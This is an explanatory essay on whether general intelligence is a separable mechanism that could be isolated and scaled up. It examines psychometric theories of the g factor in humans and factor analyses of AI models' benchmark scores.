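# Is general intelligence a separable mechanism that could be isolated and scaled up?

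## What would it mean for general intelligence to be a separable mechanism?

General intelligence is the ability to learn and solve problems across many different domains, including unfamiliar ones. Humans have more of it than other animals, and can fly aircraft and prove theorems although they evolved no instinct for either. Some researchers in neuroscience and artificial intelligence (AI) expect that this ability comes from a separable mechanism, a process distinct from stored knowledge and special skills. If they are right, engineers might identify the mechanism in brains or AI systems, rebuild it, and scale it up until it speeds up science or runs systems as complex as a city. Others think that intelligence is a large stock of knowledge and special skills, with no core mechanism to extract.

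Few people state the whole expectation in one place, but the technology writer Kevin Kelly (2026) comes close in *Without a theory of intelligence*. He asks what the smallest thing is that will produce intelligence, whether humans and machines share a universal ingredient, and what the formula is for getting more. His answer to each is that nobody knows. He compares the present with the age of steam, when engineers spent decades on inefficient machines because they had no theory of heat. Once they understood that power comes from a difference in temperature, they could pick out the hardware problems worth solving. Kelly hopes a theory of intelligence would let developers judge an approach before they spend $100 million on trying it, though he allows that no general theory may exist. He also imagines a future with thousands of kinds of artificial mind, such as one for mathematical proofs and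 another for managing the planet's climate, which fits rather badly with the idea of enlarging a single core.

Neuroscientists have made similar appeals. The Stanford physicist and neuroscientist Surya Ganguli (2026), in *Toward a Science of Intelligence*, wants to combine physics, neuroscience and AI in one science of biological and artificial networks. Bay Area Science's *One idea the science of intelligent systems needs*, a notice for a Berkeley seminar in September 2026, predicts a new discipline of "universal principles" for both kinds of intelligent system. The most explicit proposal for using brain research to build AI is The Transmitter's *Solving intelligence requires new research and funding models*, an essay by a former manager of a US brain-mapping programme, which asks for a private institute with at least $1 billion. It predicts that the institute could map the circuits behind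 decision-making in several species within five years, and then use the principles it finds to build AI that reasons better.

The opposing view also has supporters inside the industry. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice-president at Google, told MIT's Poggio Lab that he and almost everyone he knew had once expected some special structure to be the key to general intelligence. He thinks the transformer, the network design behind most current AI that works with language, contains no such structure but happens to suit training on very large collections of text using many processors at once. In his view, other designs work in much the same way, though some use computing power less efficiently. He attributes most of the progress to scale, but he does not conclude that theory is useless, since enlarging transformers has not given them a proper long-term memory.

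### Two definitions of intelligence

To search for the mechanism, we need to say what it is supposed to produce. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher on the risks of advanced AI and co-founder of the research institute MIRI, defines intelligence as efficient cross-domain optimisation, where optimisation means steering events towards outcomes that the system prefers. MIRI's *What is Intelligence?* (2013) calls the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments "optimization power". Yudkowsky's definition in effect divides that power by the resources used.

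His examples show what each word adds. A bee builds hives and a beaver builds dams, but a human who has watched both can build a dam with a honeycomb structure inside it. Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov, was extremely good at chess but could do nothing else, so it was not cross-domain. Natural selection works across many domains, having produced both the bee and the beaver, but it is inefficient because it needs millions of trials to do what a designer can do in an afternoon.

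The economist Robin Hanson objected that one cannot simply divide by "resources". A system's output depends on many different kinds of input, such as hardware, time, data and prior knowledge, and it is hard to say which of them count as its intelligence. Anyone who hopes to isolate a mechanism of intelligence has to answer this objection.

François Chollet, an AI researcher, defines intelligence as how efficiently a system learns skills over a range of tasks, taking into account its built-in knowledge, its experience, and how far the tasks depart from that experience. ARC Prize, an organisation that runs tests based on this definition, says these adjustments are needed because developers can use unlimited built-in knowledge or training data to make a system skilled at any task, which hides how poorly it copes with new ones. The organisation's latest test, described in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026),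 puts people and AI systems into unfamiliar game-like environments and counts the moves each needs to solve them on first encounter. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) objects that tests of this sort may end up measuring aptitude for one class of puzzle.

The two definitions can rate the same machine differently. An AI system that can no longer learn anything, but already knows enough to reach its goals efficiently in a thousand fields, does well by Yudkowsky's definition and badly by Chollet's. Elsewhere, though, Yudkowsky leans towards learning too. *Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?*, a page on the website of his book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, advises readers to judge generality by how much something learns, and acknowledges that no mature formal theory of generality exists.

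Both definitions describe a ratio between what a system achieves and what it uses up, without referring to anything inside the system. Such a ratio can be real even if no single part of the system is responsible for it.

### Four senses of "separable"

General intelligence might be like a car's engine or like an athlete's physical fitness. A mechanic can take out an engine and put in a bigger one. Fitness raises performance in running, rowing, football and many other sports, but it can't be taken out and replaced, because it is not a part of the body. People who speak of isolating general intelligence may be making any of four claims, and more of them are true of an engine than of fitness.

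General intelligence is *dissociable* if an injury or some other change can impair it while leaving other abilities largely intact. A car's engine is dissociable because the brakes still work after it seizes. Fitness is dissociable because a tennis player who spends six weeks in bed loses it but keeps most of their serving technique.

A capacity is *localised* if identifiable parts of a brain or an AI model carry it out. A capacity can be dissociable without being localised. Physical fitness, for example, depends on the heart, lungs, blood and muscles together. *Beyond scaling* (Wack, 2026) treats intelligence as similarly unlocalised, defending an old tradition in neuroscience that sees it as a property of the whole brain.

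A mechanism for general intelligence is *extractable* if it still works when removed from the whole system and supplied with knowledge from outside. Knowing where a mechanism is does not guarantee that it can be extracted. A modern car's engine, for example, may not start on a test bench even with fuel, because its ignition and fuel injection depend on signals from computers elsewhere in the car. A brain region might likewise work only in constant exchange with its neighbours.

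It is *compact* if one short method describes it, rather than a collection of many special-purpose ones. The principle of a petrol engine is compact, since the engine burns fuel in a closed cylinder and the expanding gas pushes a piston. The engine's control computer is extractable but not compact. A mechanic can unplug it and use it to run a second engine of the same type, but its memory holds long tables of how much fuel to inject at each speed and load, which engineers filled in by measurement. A reasoning module cut out of a brain or an AI model could also work fully and yet have no short description.

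Compactness is also ambiguous, because calling intelligence simple may mean either that a simple procedure produces it or that the result is simple. A simple procedure can have complex results. For example, the recipe for fitness is short (exercise hard, rest, repeat), but it causes many different changes in the body. Agüera y Arcas's account of the transformer supports only the claim that the procedure is simple.

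The strongest form of the expectation combines all four properties. An example is the hypothesis that the brain repeats one basic circuit of intelligence everywhere, so that whoever works out the circuit and its connections has solved the problem. Eyewire, a brain-mapping project, calls this hypothesis "seductive" but doubts that things are so simple.

### Looking for the mechanism in a neural network

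Much of the evidence comes from neural networks, the programs behind most current AI. A neural network is made of many simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, called parameters, then adds up the results and passes on a new number. A large network has many billions of parameters. Training sets their values by measuring how far the network's output is from the desired output, shifting each parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeating this an enormous number of times.

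A language model is a neural network that developers train to predict text, and then usually train further to follow instructions and solve problems. Ganguli estimates that the training text contains about ten trillion words, which would take a person some 240,000 years to read. Humans learn language from about a hundred million words. By Chollet's definition, that difference counts heavily against the model, however well it performs after training.

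Training stores the dates of battles, the grammar of French and the steps of a mathematical proof in the same set of parameters, without marking which parameters hold facts and which hold methods. Researchers therefore have to find out by experiment whether the facts and the methods can be separated.

Researchers have two basic tools, benchmarks and ablations. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks used to score and compare models. It measures what a model can do but gives little evidence of how the model does it. In an ablation, researchers remove or disable part of the network and see which abilities disappear, much as neurologists learn from patients with brain injuries. Ablations give direct evidence about whether an ability is dissociable and localised, but they are easy to over-interpret. Removing a fuse can stop a car, even though the fuse is not the engine. If an ability disappears,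 it needed the missing part, but researchers would have to run that part somewhere else to show that it is enough by itself.

### The argument in five premises

The expectation that opened this section combines several claims, which come apart as follows.

1. One general capacity underlies performance in many domains.
2. Researchers can separate the mechanism of that capacity from knowledge and special skills.
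3. The mechanism is compact enough to rebuild.
4. Enlarging it raises performance broadly.
5. A shortage of such performance is what holds back science and the management of cities.

Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the next. For example, people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists summarise this pattern in a single statistical factor, g. Serpico and Frixione (2018), in *Can the g Factor Play a Role in Artificial General Intelligence Research?*, accept the statistic but doubt that any one mechanism in the brain corresponds to it, since several processes that interact during development could produce the same pattern. Similarly, good runners are often decent rowers, and the explanation involves several organs. Serpico and Frixione add that building a single general-purpose mechanism may be the wrong strategy for AI.

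Separating the mechanism from knowledge may be hard, even in principle. The page from Yudkowsky and Soares's book compares two newcomers to a town. Alice memorises the routes she needs, while Beth studies a map and can then drive anywhere, or even design a street layout for another town. Beth is meant to illustrate a deeper kind of learning, but the map is itself a piece of knowledge. Without it, she could not use her skill at planning routes, so it is not obvious whether her advantage comes from the mechanism or from what she knows. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), from the organisers of Chollet's tests, similarly reports that how well leading AI systems reasoned still depended on how much relevant knowledge they had.

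A mechanism does not have to be compact to be rebuilt, since engineers can copy a complicated thing if they can record enough of it. In *Toward a foundational brain model of intelligence*, the neuroscientist Xiao-Jing Wang proposes something similar, a computer model that includes the brain's wiring and cell types and learns many tasks. A mechanism with a short description would be far easier to rebuild, but the brain's anatomy offers mixed evidence that one exists. Ganguli points out that vertebrates have kept the same modular plan for five hundred million years, with a cortex, basal ganglia, thalamus and cerebellum that each follow their own learning rules. A set of four or more cooperating methods might still count as compact, though it is not a single circuit.

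AI seems to offer its best evidence on whether general intelligence can be scaled up. Ganguli describes scaling laws, which are regular mathematical relationships between a network's performance and its size, its training data and the computing power used to train it. But developers in those cases enlarged the whole system and the text it learned from, so the laws do not show what would happen if someone enlarged a reasoning mechanism and held knowledge fixed. Wack doubts that size is the right variable. He places rodents, primates, humans and cetaceans (whales and dolphins) at four levels of intelligence, distinguished by the architecture of the brain's feedback signals.

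On the other hand, isolation may be unnecessary. Even if the second and third premises are false, AI developers could keep improving general ability by enlarging entire systems, just as an athlete improves fitness without locating it. They would, however, have to give up the hope of finding a small, understandable core, and with it Kelly's hope of knowing in advance which training runs are worth the money.

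The fifth premise is that a shortage of general intelligence is what limits progress. ARC Prize calls the general ability to acquire skills and reason a prerequisite for an intelligence that accelerates innovation. That is plausible, but something else may be limiting progress. A laboratory may be waiting for a cell culture to grow, and a city may be waiting for money to replace its water mains or for residents to agree on where a tram line should run.

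## Why do people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others?

In *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured* (1904), the British psychologist Charles Spearman compared schoolchildren's performance in classics, French, English, mathematics and music, and their ability to tell musical notes apart. Children who did well at one tended to do well at all the others. Psychologists have since found the same pattern, which they call the positive manifold, across many kinds of mental test and many populations. This pattern is the main reason to believe the first of the five premises, that one general capacity underlies performance in many domains.

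A correlation ranges from −1 to 1. It is 1 if two sets of scores rise together in perfect step, and 0 if one set doesn't help predict the other. In Spearman's data, classics and French correlated at 0.83. The lowest of the fifteen correlations was, surprisingly, between music and the ability to tell notes apart, at 0.40.

### How factor analysis finds g

Spearman suspected that a single quantity, which he called g, was raising or lowering all six scores together. Suppose each child's score in a subject depends on g and an ability specific to that subject. The correlation between a subject and g is called that subject's loading. If the subjects share only g, the correlation between any two of them must equal the product of their loadings. Factor analysis finds the loadings that best reproduce the table of correlations.

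The loadings for Spearman's table are 0.958 for classics, 0.882 for French, 0.803 for English, 0.750 for mathematics, 0.673 for telling notes apart and 0.646 for music. The predicted correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings, so classics and music should correlate at 0.958 × 0.646 = 0.62. The actual figure was 0.63. The six loadings reproduce most of the fifteen correlations fairly closely.

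Squaring a test's loading gives the share of its variance (roughly, of the differences between people's scores) that g accounts for. The average share is 63% in Spearman's table and 48% in a Scottish sample who took the eleven parts of a Wechsler test, a standard intelligence test for adults. David Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) gives the usual range as 40 to 60%. The choice of tests seems to matter little, since the paper cites research in which test batteries with different designers and aims produced g factors that correlated with one another above 0.95.

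### Fluid reasoning and crystallised knowledge

A single factor never accounts for all the correlations between tests. In the Scottish sample, two tests that involve assembling shapes correlated at 0.58, although their loadings on g predict only 0.39, so they must share something besides g. The American psychologist John Carroll reviewed a large number of factor analyses and arranged the abilities they identified in a hierarchy, with g at the top, a few broad abilities beneath it and many narrow ones at the bottom.

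Two of the broad abilities are fluid reasoning and crystallised knowledge. Fluid reasoning is the ability to solve new problems without relying on learned facts, such as working out which shape completes a pattern. Crystallised knowledge is the use of what one has learned, such as the meanings of words. *Binet's Error* (Anderson, 2017) describes crystallised knowledge as what builds up when people apply fluid reasoning to the world.

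This looks like the separation between mechanism and knowledge that the second premise requires. Anderson also reports that the psychologist Jan-Eric Gustafsson, using data on 1,000 people, found fluid reasoning and g to be statistically the same factor. But in the Scottish sample, vocabulary had the highest loading of the eleven tests, 0.83, so the best single measure of g was a test of knowledge. Perhaps people who reason well learn more words from the same reading. A table of correlations does not cleanly separate mechanism from knowledge.

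### g as a statistic and g as a cause

Krakauer distinguishes psychometric g, a statistic calculated from test scores, from psychological g, which would be a single capacity that causes those scores. Psychometric g certainly exists, but psychologists have argued for over a century about whether psychological g does.

Van der Maas, Kan and colleagues (2017), in *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*, use two examples to explain the difference between a common cause and a summary. A factor analysis of readings from imprecise thermometers in many places will yield one factor, the temperature, which causes all the readings. An economic index also summarises many measurements in one number, but it does not cause the companies in it to prosper. Factor analysis can produce a g in either situation. Kevin McGrew (2026), lead author of the Woodcock-Johnson, a well-known battery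 of intelligence tests, takes the second view in *Beyond IQ*, that g may be an emergent property and not a biological entity in the brain.

### A single capacity

Spearman took the first view. He thought that g tapped a "mental energy" with some unknown physical source, according to Bower's *Essence of g*. Arthur Jensen, the best-known defender of g later in the century, suggested that the source was how fast or efficiently the nervous system processes information. If everyone uses much the same mental processes, people who carry them out faster will do better at everything.

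The best evidence for this comes from a task that requires almost no thought. A researcher shows two lines for a fraction of a second, covers them with another image, and asks which was longer. A person's inspection time is the shortest exposure at which they answer correctly about 70% of the time. Anderson puts its correlation with IQ at around 0.5, which is very high for such a simple task, though it accounts for only a quarter of the variance. Critics reply that some people may find a better strategy for the task, in which case inspection time measures more than speed.

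Van der Maas and colleagues complain more broadly that after a hundred years of research, researchers still don't agree on what g is, how it develops or how it affects test scores.

### Many small components

In *A Hierarchy without a General Factor* (1916), Godfrey Thomson showed that tables like Spearman's could arise without a general factor. Spearman had noticed that each column of his tables was roughly a constant multiple of every other column, and he took this as the mark of g. Thomson reproduced this pattern with dice. He threw 145 dice for each of 36 imaginary boys and calculated each boy's scores on ten "tests" by adding up certain dice for each test. Of the 145 dice, 109 counted towards only one test each, and the other 36 counted towards several tests, but never more than five. Spearman's check should give 1 when there is a general factor, and it gave 1.04 for Thomson's dice.

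Two of these scores correlate only because they share dice. One test used 20 dice and another used 21, and they shared five, so their expected correlation was 5/√(20 × 21) = 0.244.

Thomson had chosen this arrangement carefully, but he later found that a random one would work as well. In his sampling theory, every test draws at random on a large pool of small, independent components of the mind, which he called bonds. Suppose the pool holds 1,000 equally important bonds, and a vocabulary test draws on 640 of them and a pattern puzzle on 360. By chance, the two tests will share about 0.64 × 0.36 × 1,000 = 230 bonds. Dividing this by √(640 × 360) = 480 gives a correlation of 0.48.

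More generally, two tests that draw on shares p₁ and p₂ of N components have about p₁p₂N components in common. Their expected correlation is p₁p₂N/√(p₁N × p₂N), or √(p₁p₂). This correlation is always positive, so a positive manifold appears with no general mechanism. A third test that draws on 250 components should correlate at 0.40 with vocabulary and at 0.30 with the puzzle. Factor analysis of the three tests would produce a g with loadings of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5, because multiplying each pair of loadings gives the correlation between those two tests.

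Thomson warned readers not to conclude that general ability is a fiction, since his argument left the question open. Correlations have not settled it since. Research described in *Measuring mental capacity* found Thomson's and Spearman's models to be statistically indistinguishable, though they imply very different things about how the brain works.

Gavan Tredoux (2025), in *A Gaggle of g's*, thinks that Thomson assumed what he set out to explain, because a component that can help with any test is already a small piece of general ability, and √p is just a g loading under another name. Tredoux is right that the correlations depend on every test drawing from the same pool. But a thousand independent components are not a mechanism that anyone could isolate, and a person with high g would just have more good ones. His stronger objection is that Thomson's model includes nothing to coordinate the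 components. Hard problems have steps that depend on one another, so something must divide up the work and combine the results.

### Abilities that help each other grow

Han van der Maas and other psychologists at the University of Amsterdam suggested that abilities correlate because each helps the others to develop, an idea they call mutualism. A child who knows more words can follow more explanations, and a child who reasons well can work out what more new words mean. They adapted an equation that ecologists use for species that benefit one another. For each ability i,

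dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ/Kᵢ

Here xᵢ is the current level of ability i, dxᵢ/dt is how fast it is growing, and aᵢ is a growth rate specific to that ability. Kᵢ is the level at which it would stop growing without help from other abilities. The first term describes growth without that help, which starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off as xᵢ approaches Kᵢ. The second term adds the help from every other ability j, where Mᵢⱼ is how much ability j contributes to ability i. Another equation, Kᵢ = cᵢGᵢ + (1 − cᵢ)Eᵢ, defines the limit as a weighted average of genetic influences Gᵢ and environmental influences Eᵢ.

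Growth stops when the two terms cancel, at xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼ. Suppose a person has only two abilities, vocabulary and reasoning, each with a limit of 10, and M is 0.2 in both directions. Both abilities settle at 12.5. If another person's limit for vocabulary is 15, their reasoning settles at about 13.5 instead of 12.5, even though their limit for reasoning is still 10. In a population where the two limits vary equally and independently, adult vocabulary and reasoning will correlate at about 0.38.

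No single quantity in this model makes some people better at everything. Van der Maas and colleagues report that all the tests can still correlate positively when the interactions are weak and sparse, and when a few are negative. They also prove that a simple version of the model implies exactly the same correlations as a model with a single g that loads equally on every test.

### A few shared bottlenecks

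Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway's process overlap theory, published in 2016, revises Thomson's idea. Tests draw on many separate processes, but almost every test needs a few executive processes, which control attention and working memory (the ability to hold and manipulate information for a short time). *How Executive Processes Explain the Overlap* lists three likely ones: updating what one holds in mind, inhibiting a distracting response, and shifting between tasks. Other processes, such as those for handling words or shapes, matter only in their own domain.

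*In Search of the Executive Cognitive Processes Proposed by Process-Overlap Theory* gives a formal version of the theory in which verbal processes can compensate for one another's weaknesses, but executive processes cannot. As a simplified example, suppose solving a puzzle requires both remembering its rules and ignoring a tempting wrong answer. Someone with a 90% chance of doing each will solve it 81% of the time. If their chance of remembering the rules falls to 30%, they will solve it only 27% of the time, and even ignoring the wrong answer every time would raise that only to 30%. A weak executive process lowers scores on both verbal and spatial tests, so the scores correlate.

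On this account, g is a composite of several abilities, though a less scattered one than Thomson's. The theory also explains why g, fluid reasoning and working memory correlate so strongly.

Research on executive processes gives the theory mixed support. Anderson describes a study by Akira Miyake and colleagues in which updating, inhibition and shifting were related but distinct, with correlations between 0.42 and 0.63. A follow-up found that only updating predicted fluid and crystallised ability, though many other studies have linked intelligence to the other two as well. The correlations among the three processes are a problem for the theory because they might have a common cause, which would reintroduce something like Spearman's g.

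### What could tell the explanations apart

Researchers cannot tell the theories apart using correlations from a single occasion, so they have looked at how abilities change over time. If growth in g drives development, reasoning and vocabulary should grow together. If people use their reasoning ability to acquire knowledge, as the psychologist Raymond Cattell proposed, good reasoners should gain more vocabulary, but a large vocabulary should not improve reasoning. If mutualism is right, each should speed up the other's growth.

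*Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development* (Kievit et al., 2017) compared these three predictions in 785 people aged 14 to 25, 566 of whom took the tests twice, about a year and a half apart. People who began with higher scores in either vocabulary or reasoning gained more in the other. Mutualism fitted the data best. *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning in Young Children* (Kievit, Hofman and Nation, 2019) found the same in 227 children aged six to eight, tested three times. The second study also used simulations to check that data of this kind would have favoured one of the other models if that model had been true.

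These are the best results for any of the four explanations, but they cover only two abilities, and nobody experimentally raised one to see whether the other improved, so a good school or a talkative family might have improved both. The psychologist Gilles Gignac objects that mutualism should produce weak correlations in small children that strengthen as they grow, whereas g is stable from the age of three. Van der Maas and his colleague Kees-Jan Kan reply that Gignac's main premise is wrong.

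Other evidence about age counts against a single cause. Anderson argues that processing speed explains why some children are brighter than others of the same age, while executive control explains why older children outperform younger ones. Later in life, abilities decline at different rates. According to *The Precipitous Decline in Reasoning and Other Key Abilities with Age*, an account of ageing that relies on g alone is too simple.

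Training should be a more direct test of these theories. If one capacity limits performance everywhere, exercises that raise it should improve scores on every test. Sampling theory predicts improvement only on tests that share the trained components, while process overlap theory predicts wide gains from strengthening an executive process that had limited a person's performance. Van der Maas and colleagues report that the benefits of training are often weak and limited to related abilities. This fits mutualism with weak interactions, and also sampling theory if the trained skill uses few components. It does not refute Spearman's theory, because a single capacity might exist and be hard to train, just as adults differ in height but cannot grow taller through exercise.

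The genetic evidence is not decisive. Genes account for more of the variation in g as people grow older. This could reflect a single biological cause, but mutualism predicts the same increase, even when the limits on different abilities are unrelated. Sampling theory can also accommodate genetic influence if each gene affects a narrow process that many abilities use. To favour a single cause, researchers would need to show that the same genes act directly on a shared capacity, rather than on particular abilities that then affect the rest.

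### How well g predicts performance at work

Defenders of g often say it predicts success outside the testing room. For decades textbooks put the correlation between intelligence tests and job performance at about 0.5, but that figure depends heavily on statistical corrections. Studies up to the 1960s mostly found correlations of 0.20 to 0.30. Later researchers reanalysed the same data and adjusted for the unreliability of supervisors' ratings and for employers' tendency not to hire low scorers, which narrows the range of scores among the people studied. *The Precipitous Decline in Reasoning and Other Key Abilities with Age* reports that these adjustments doubled the correlations.

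Newer data give lower figures. In *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability and Job Performance*, Paul Sackett and colleagues (2023) combined 153 samples from this century, covering 40,740 people, and found an average correlation between the two of 0.16, or 0.22 after corrections. The largest recent synthesis, in the *Journal of Business and Psychology*, covers over 109,000 workers in more than 200 samples. According to Dolan's *Intelligence tests are a weaker predictor of job performance than long believed* (2026), its estimate of the tests' predictive power is less than half the textbook benchmark.

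Critics of Sackett's work say he corrected too little for the narrow range of scores and ignored how complex the jobs were. Still, a correlation of 0.22 accounts for only about 5% of the variance in job performance, compared with 25% for a correlation of 0.5. So g predicts job performance, but much of what makes people good at their jobs depends on other things. We can't learn what g is from these correlations, because an index can predict performance as well as a cause can.

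### Is there one general capacity in humans?

The first premise is true of humans if it means only that mental abilities are correlated. The stronger claim, that a single capacity causes the correlation, is unproven, and I don't think it is the most likely explanation. Studies of development support mutualism, and van der Maas and colleagues, who proposed it, think that shared components, mutual reinforcement between abilities and central processes may all contribute.

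If Spearman was right, anyone who wants to build the mechanism has one quantity to look for. If Kovacs and Conway are right, the best candidates are a few executive processes, and scaling up one of them would help only until another became the bottleneck. If mutualism is right, g is a result of development, and no part of an adult brain corresponds to it.

A general mechanism could also exist without showing up in test scores, because factor analysis detects only what varies between people. If every car in a fleet had the same engine, differences in speed would come from the tyres and the load, and a statistical study of those differences would not detect the engine.

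## Do AI models share one general ability?

Researchers can give AI models a battery of tests, as Spearman did with schoolchildren, and look for a general factor in the scores. Many use principal component analysis, a close relative of factor analysis. The first component is the weighted sum of test scores that captures the most variance between models, and further components describe the remaining variance. With five tests, the first component would account for little more than a fifth of the variance if the scores were unrelated, and all of it if they were perfectly correlated.

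In 2024 David Ilić and the psychologist Gilles Gignac published an early study of this kind, covering 591 language models and twelve tests. *One Capability or Many* (Zhu, 2026) gives the average correlation between their tests as 0.73, and Krakauer reports that a general factor accounted for about 66% of the variance. Ilić and Gignac called this factor general achievement, not general intelligence. They thought it resembled crystallised knowledge and found little evidence of fluid reasoning.

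### How strong the general factor is

Krakauer collected published scores for 39 models, released between 2019 and 2025, on 14 benchmarks. More than half of the scores were missing, so his main analysis uses the 19 models with scores on the same five benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. The first component accounted for 90% of the variance, far above the 40 to 60% typical of people, and all five benchmarks contributed almost equally to it.

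Larger samples give somewhat lower figures. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, analysed 156 models on ten benchmarks and found a single factor that accounted for 75% of the variance. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) puts the share at almost 70% in another collection of scores. *AGC-Bench* (2026) reports the same pattern in creative work, with one factor accounting for 81.5% of the variance for 83 models on six kinds of task. In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026), which covers 84 models, those that did well overall tended to do better on 131 of the 133 benchmarks.

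If mathematics and programming were quite separate abilities, AI models' scores on two mathematics tests should correlate much more strongly than their scores on a mathematics test and a programming test. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, sorted benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other. The median correlation was 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories, a surprisingly small gap.

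The Epoch Capabilities Index relies on this agreement to combine dozens of benchmarks into one score for each model. Epoch AI fits an S-shaped curve to each benchmark that predicts a model's score from its index value. With these curves, old and new models can be compared even if the tests that challenged the old ones are too easy for the new ones. Like g, though, the index may only summarize test scores rather than measure a single underlying ability.

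### Why release dates inflate the correlations

Newer models are better than older ones at almost everything, and this alone can produce a general factor. Suppose chess and translation are unrelated skills and developers work on both. Over five years, the average score on each rises from 20 to 35, 50, 65 and 80. Four models come out each year. One is 10 points above that year's average in both skills, one is 10 points below in both, and the other two are each above average in one skill and below in the other. Within any single year, a model's chess score therefore doesn't help predict its translation score.

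Across all twenty models, the yearly averages have a variance of 450 and the differences within each year add 100, so each skill has a total variance of 550. Only the 450 is common to both skills, so the correlation between chess and translation is 450/550 = 0.82, and the first component accounts for 91% of the variance. By coincidence, 0.82 is also the average correlation between benchmarks in Krakauer's data. If we subtract each year's average from the scores, the correlation drops to zero and the first component's share drops to 50%, the lowest possible for two tests.

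Results on real benchmarks often come from models released many years apart. Epoch AI gives the example of a test that measures how long a task AI systems can complete, which has results for models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025). Models that far apart will rank in the same order on almost any test. Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* says this partly explains some of the high correlations, even on benchmarks where current models differ.

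Release date explains only part of the correlation between benchmarks. When Krakauer removed the steady upward trend from each benchmark, the first component's share fell from 90% to 77%, and all ten correlations between the five tests stayed positive. Zhu ran a similar check on July 2026 scores for 96 model configurations on twelve benchmarks. (A configuration is a model at one setting, such as high or low reasoning effort.) The main factor's share of the variance common to the tests fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. The estimate of this drop is imprecise, with a 95% interval from a small rise to a fall of 33 percentage points, but parallel analysis still gave exactly one factor after the correction. This standard test keeps only factors larger than those in random tables of the same size.

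Neither correction is perfect. If a real general ability exists and improves every year, subtracting the trend removes some of it along with the coincidences. It also leaves in anything else that makes one model better than another released on the same day.

### Other reasons for scores to rise together

The most obvious of these is size. When a developer releases a large model and a small one together, the large one usually does better on every task. Ilić and Gignac's general factor correlated at about 0.6 with the number of parameters. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) examined 19 sets of reasoning and language problems, from tracking shuffled objects to understanding sport. One factor accounted for 72% of the variance shared between the sets, and models with more parameters tended to score higher on it. Controlling for size reduced the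 average correlation between the sets from 0.64 to 0.48, so size explains some of the pattern but not all of it.

Models also learn from overlapping collections of internet text. A model trained on a fuller collection will know more chemistry and more law, even though knowing chemistry does not help anyone interpret a contract. Developers also know which benchmarks customers and journalists look at, and try to improve on all of them. Krakauer points out that psychologists who test people do not have this problem, because nobody designs people to do well on a particular set of tests.

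In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) studied more than 4,000 models on a public leaderboard. They warn that many are modified, merged or compressed versions of a few original models, so the sample contains much less information than 4,000 unrelated test-takers would provide.

Saturation can push the correlations down as well as up. A benchmark is saturated when the best models score close to the maximum. If one model gets 97% and another 98%, the difference is mostly luck and predicts little about their scores on other tests. Zhu reports that Mubashara Akhtar and colleagues found that nearly half of sixty benchmarks were saturated, and that older benchmarks were saturated more often. A general factor may therefore seem to weaken only because the tests have become too easy.

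### Whether the general factor is weakening

Krakauer believes the general factor really is weakening. He divided the models into periods and analysed four benchmarks in each. The first component's share of the variance peaked at 92% for models from March 2023 to March 2024, when most developers were enlarging similar networks. It fell to 80% over the next six months and to 64% after September 2024, when models that reason at length before answering arrived. He suggests the field is splitting between models that search deeply for an answer and models that recall a great deal.

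The last figure comes from only four models. In his significance tests, random scores for seven models on four benchmarks gave a first component of 64% or more about one time in twenty, and random scores for four models would do so more often. So 64% is compatible with a strong general factor, a weak one or none. When he pooled all the periods, the first component stayed above 90%, although the older models dominate that calculation. No second component was significant in any analysis he could test.

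The earlier decline is better supported. On five benchmarks, the share fell from 92% in the period ending in March 2024 to 77% in the next, with seven models in each period. Release date may explain part of this decline, because the earlier period lasted thirteen months and the later one six, which gave the trend more time to inflate the earlier figure. Krakauer argues that release date cannot be responsible because there is little time for a trend within a period. Some of the decline may be real, but seven models per period are too few to say how much.

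He also subtracted the first component from the five sets of scores, after which seven of the ten correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. He takes this as a sign that models gain one skill at the expense of another, but most of it follows from the arithmetic. Since the five tests count almost equally toward the first component, removing it is nearly the same as subtracting each model's own average. A model that beats its own average in mathematics must fall below it on some other test. With five tests, this produces an average correlation of about −0.25 even if no skill comes at the expense of any other.

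Some pairs of tests correlate more strongly than others, so AI models seem to have narrower groups of abilities beneath the general factor, as people do. After Krakauer removed only the time trend, school arithmetic correlated at 0.90 with programming but at 0.47 with graduate-level science. Competition mathematics correlated at 0.86 with graduate-level science.

Krakauer draws a much broader conclusion, that AI models grow more complicated as they improve. Astronomers using Ptolemy's system accounted for new observations by adding epicycles, circles that moved on other circles, until Kepler and Newton replaced the system with a few laws. Krakauer thinks AI is becoming more complex instead. Developers have added long chains of reasoning, specialised sub-networks, code interpreters and web search, and performance has kept improving. If he is right, each generation of models makes it harder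 to defend the premise that the mechanism of general intelligence is compact.

His correlations cannot establish this, however, because a hundred complicated models could differ only in how good they are overall, and one component would then account for all the differences between them. The claim rests mainly on what developers have added to models over time, and some of those additions, such as web search, are tools outside the network.

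### One underlying ability, or many that developers improve together

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examines scores from the 39 benchmarks behind the capabilities index. The first component accounts for about half the variance, less than in most of the other studies. The second is barely larger than chance would produce. Models that score high on it are good at carrying out tasks on a computer but relatively poor at vision and advanced mathematics. Epoch named it "Claudiness" because the five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, while the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

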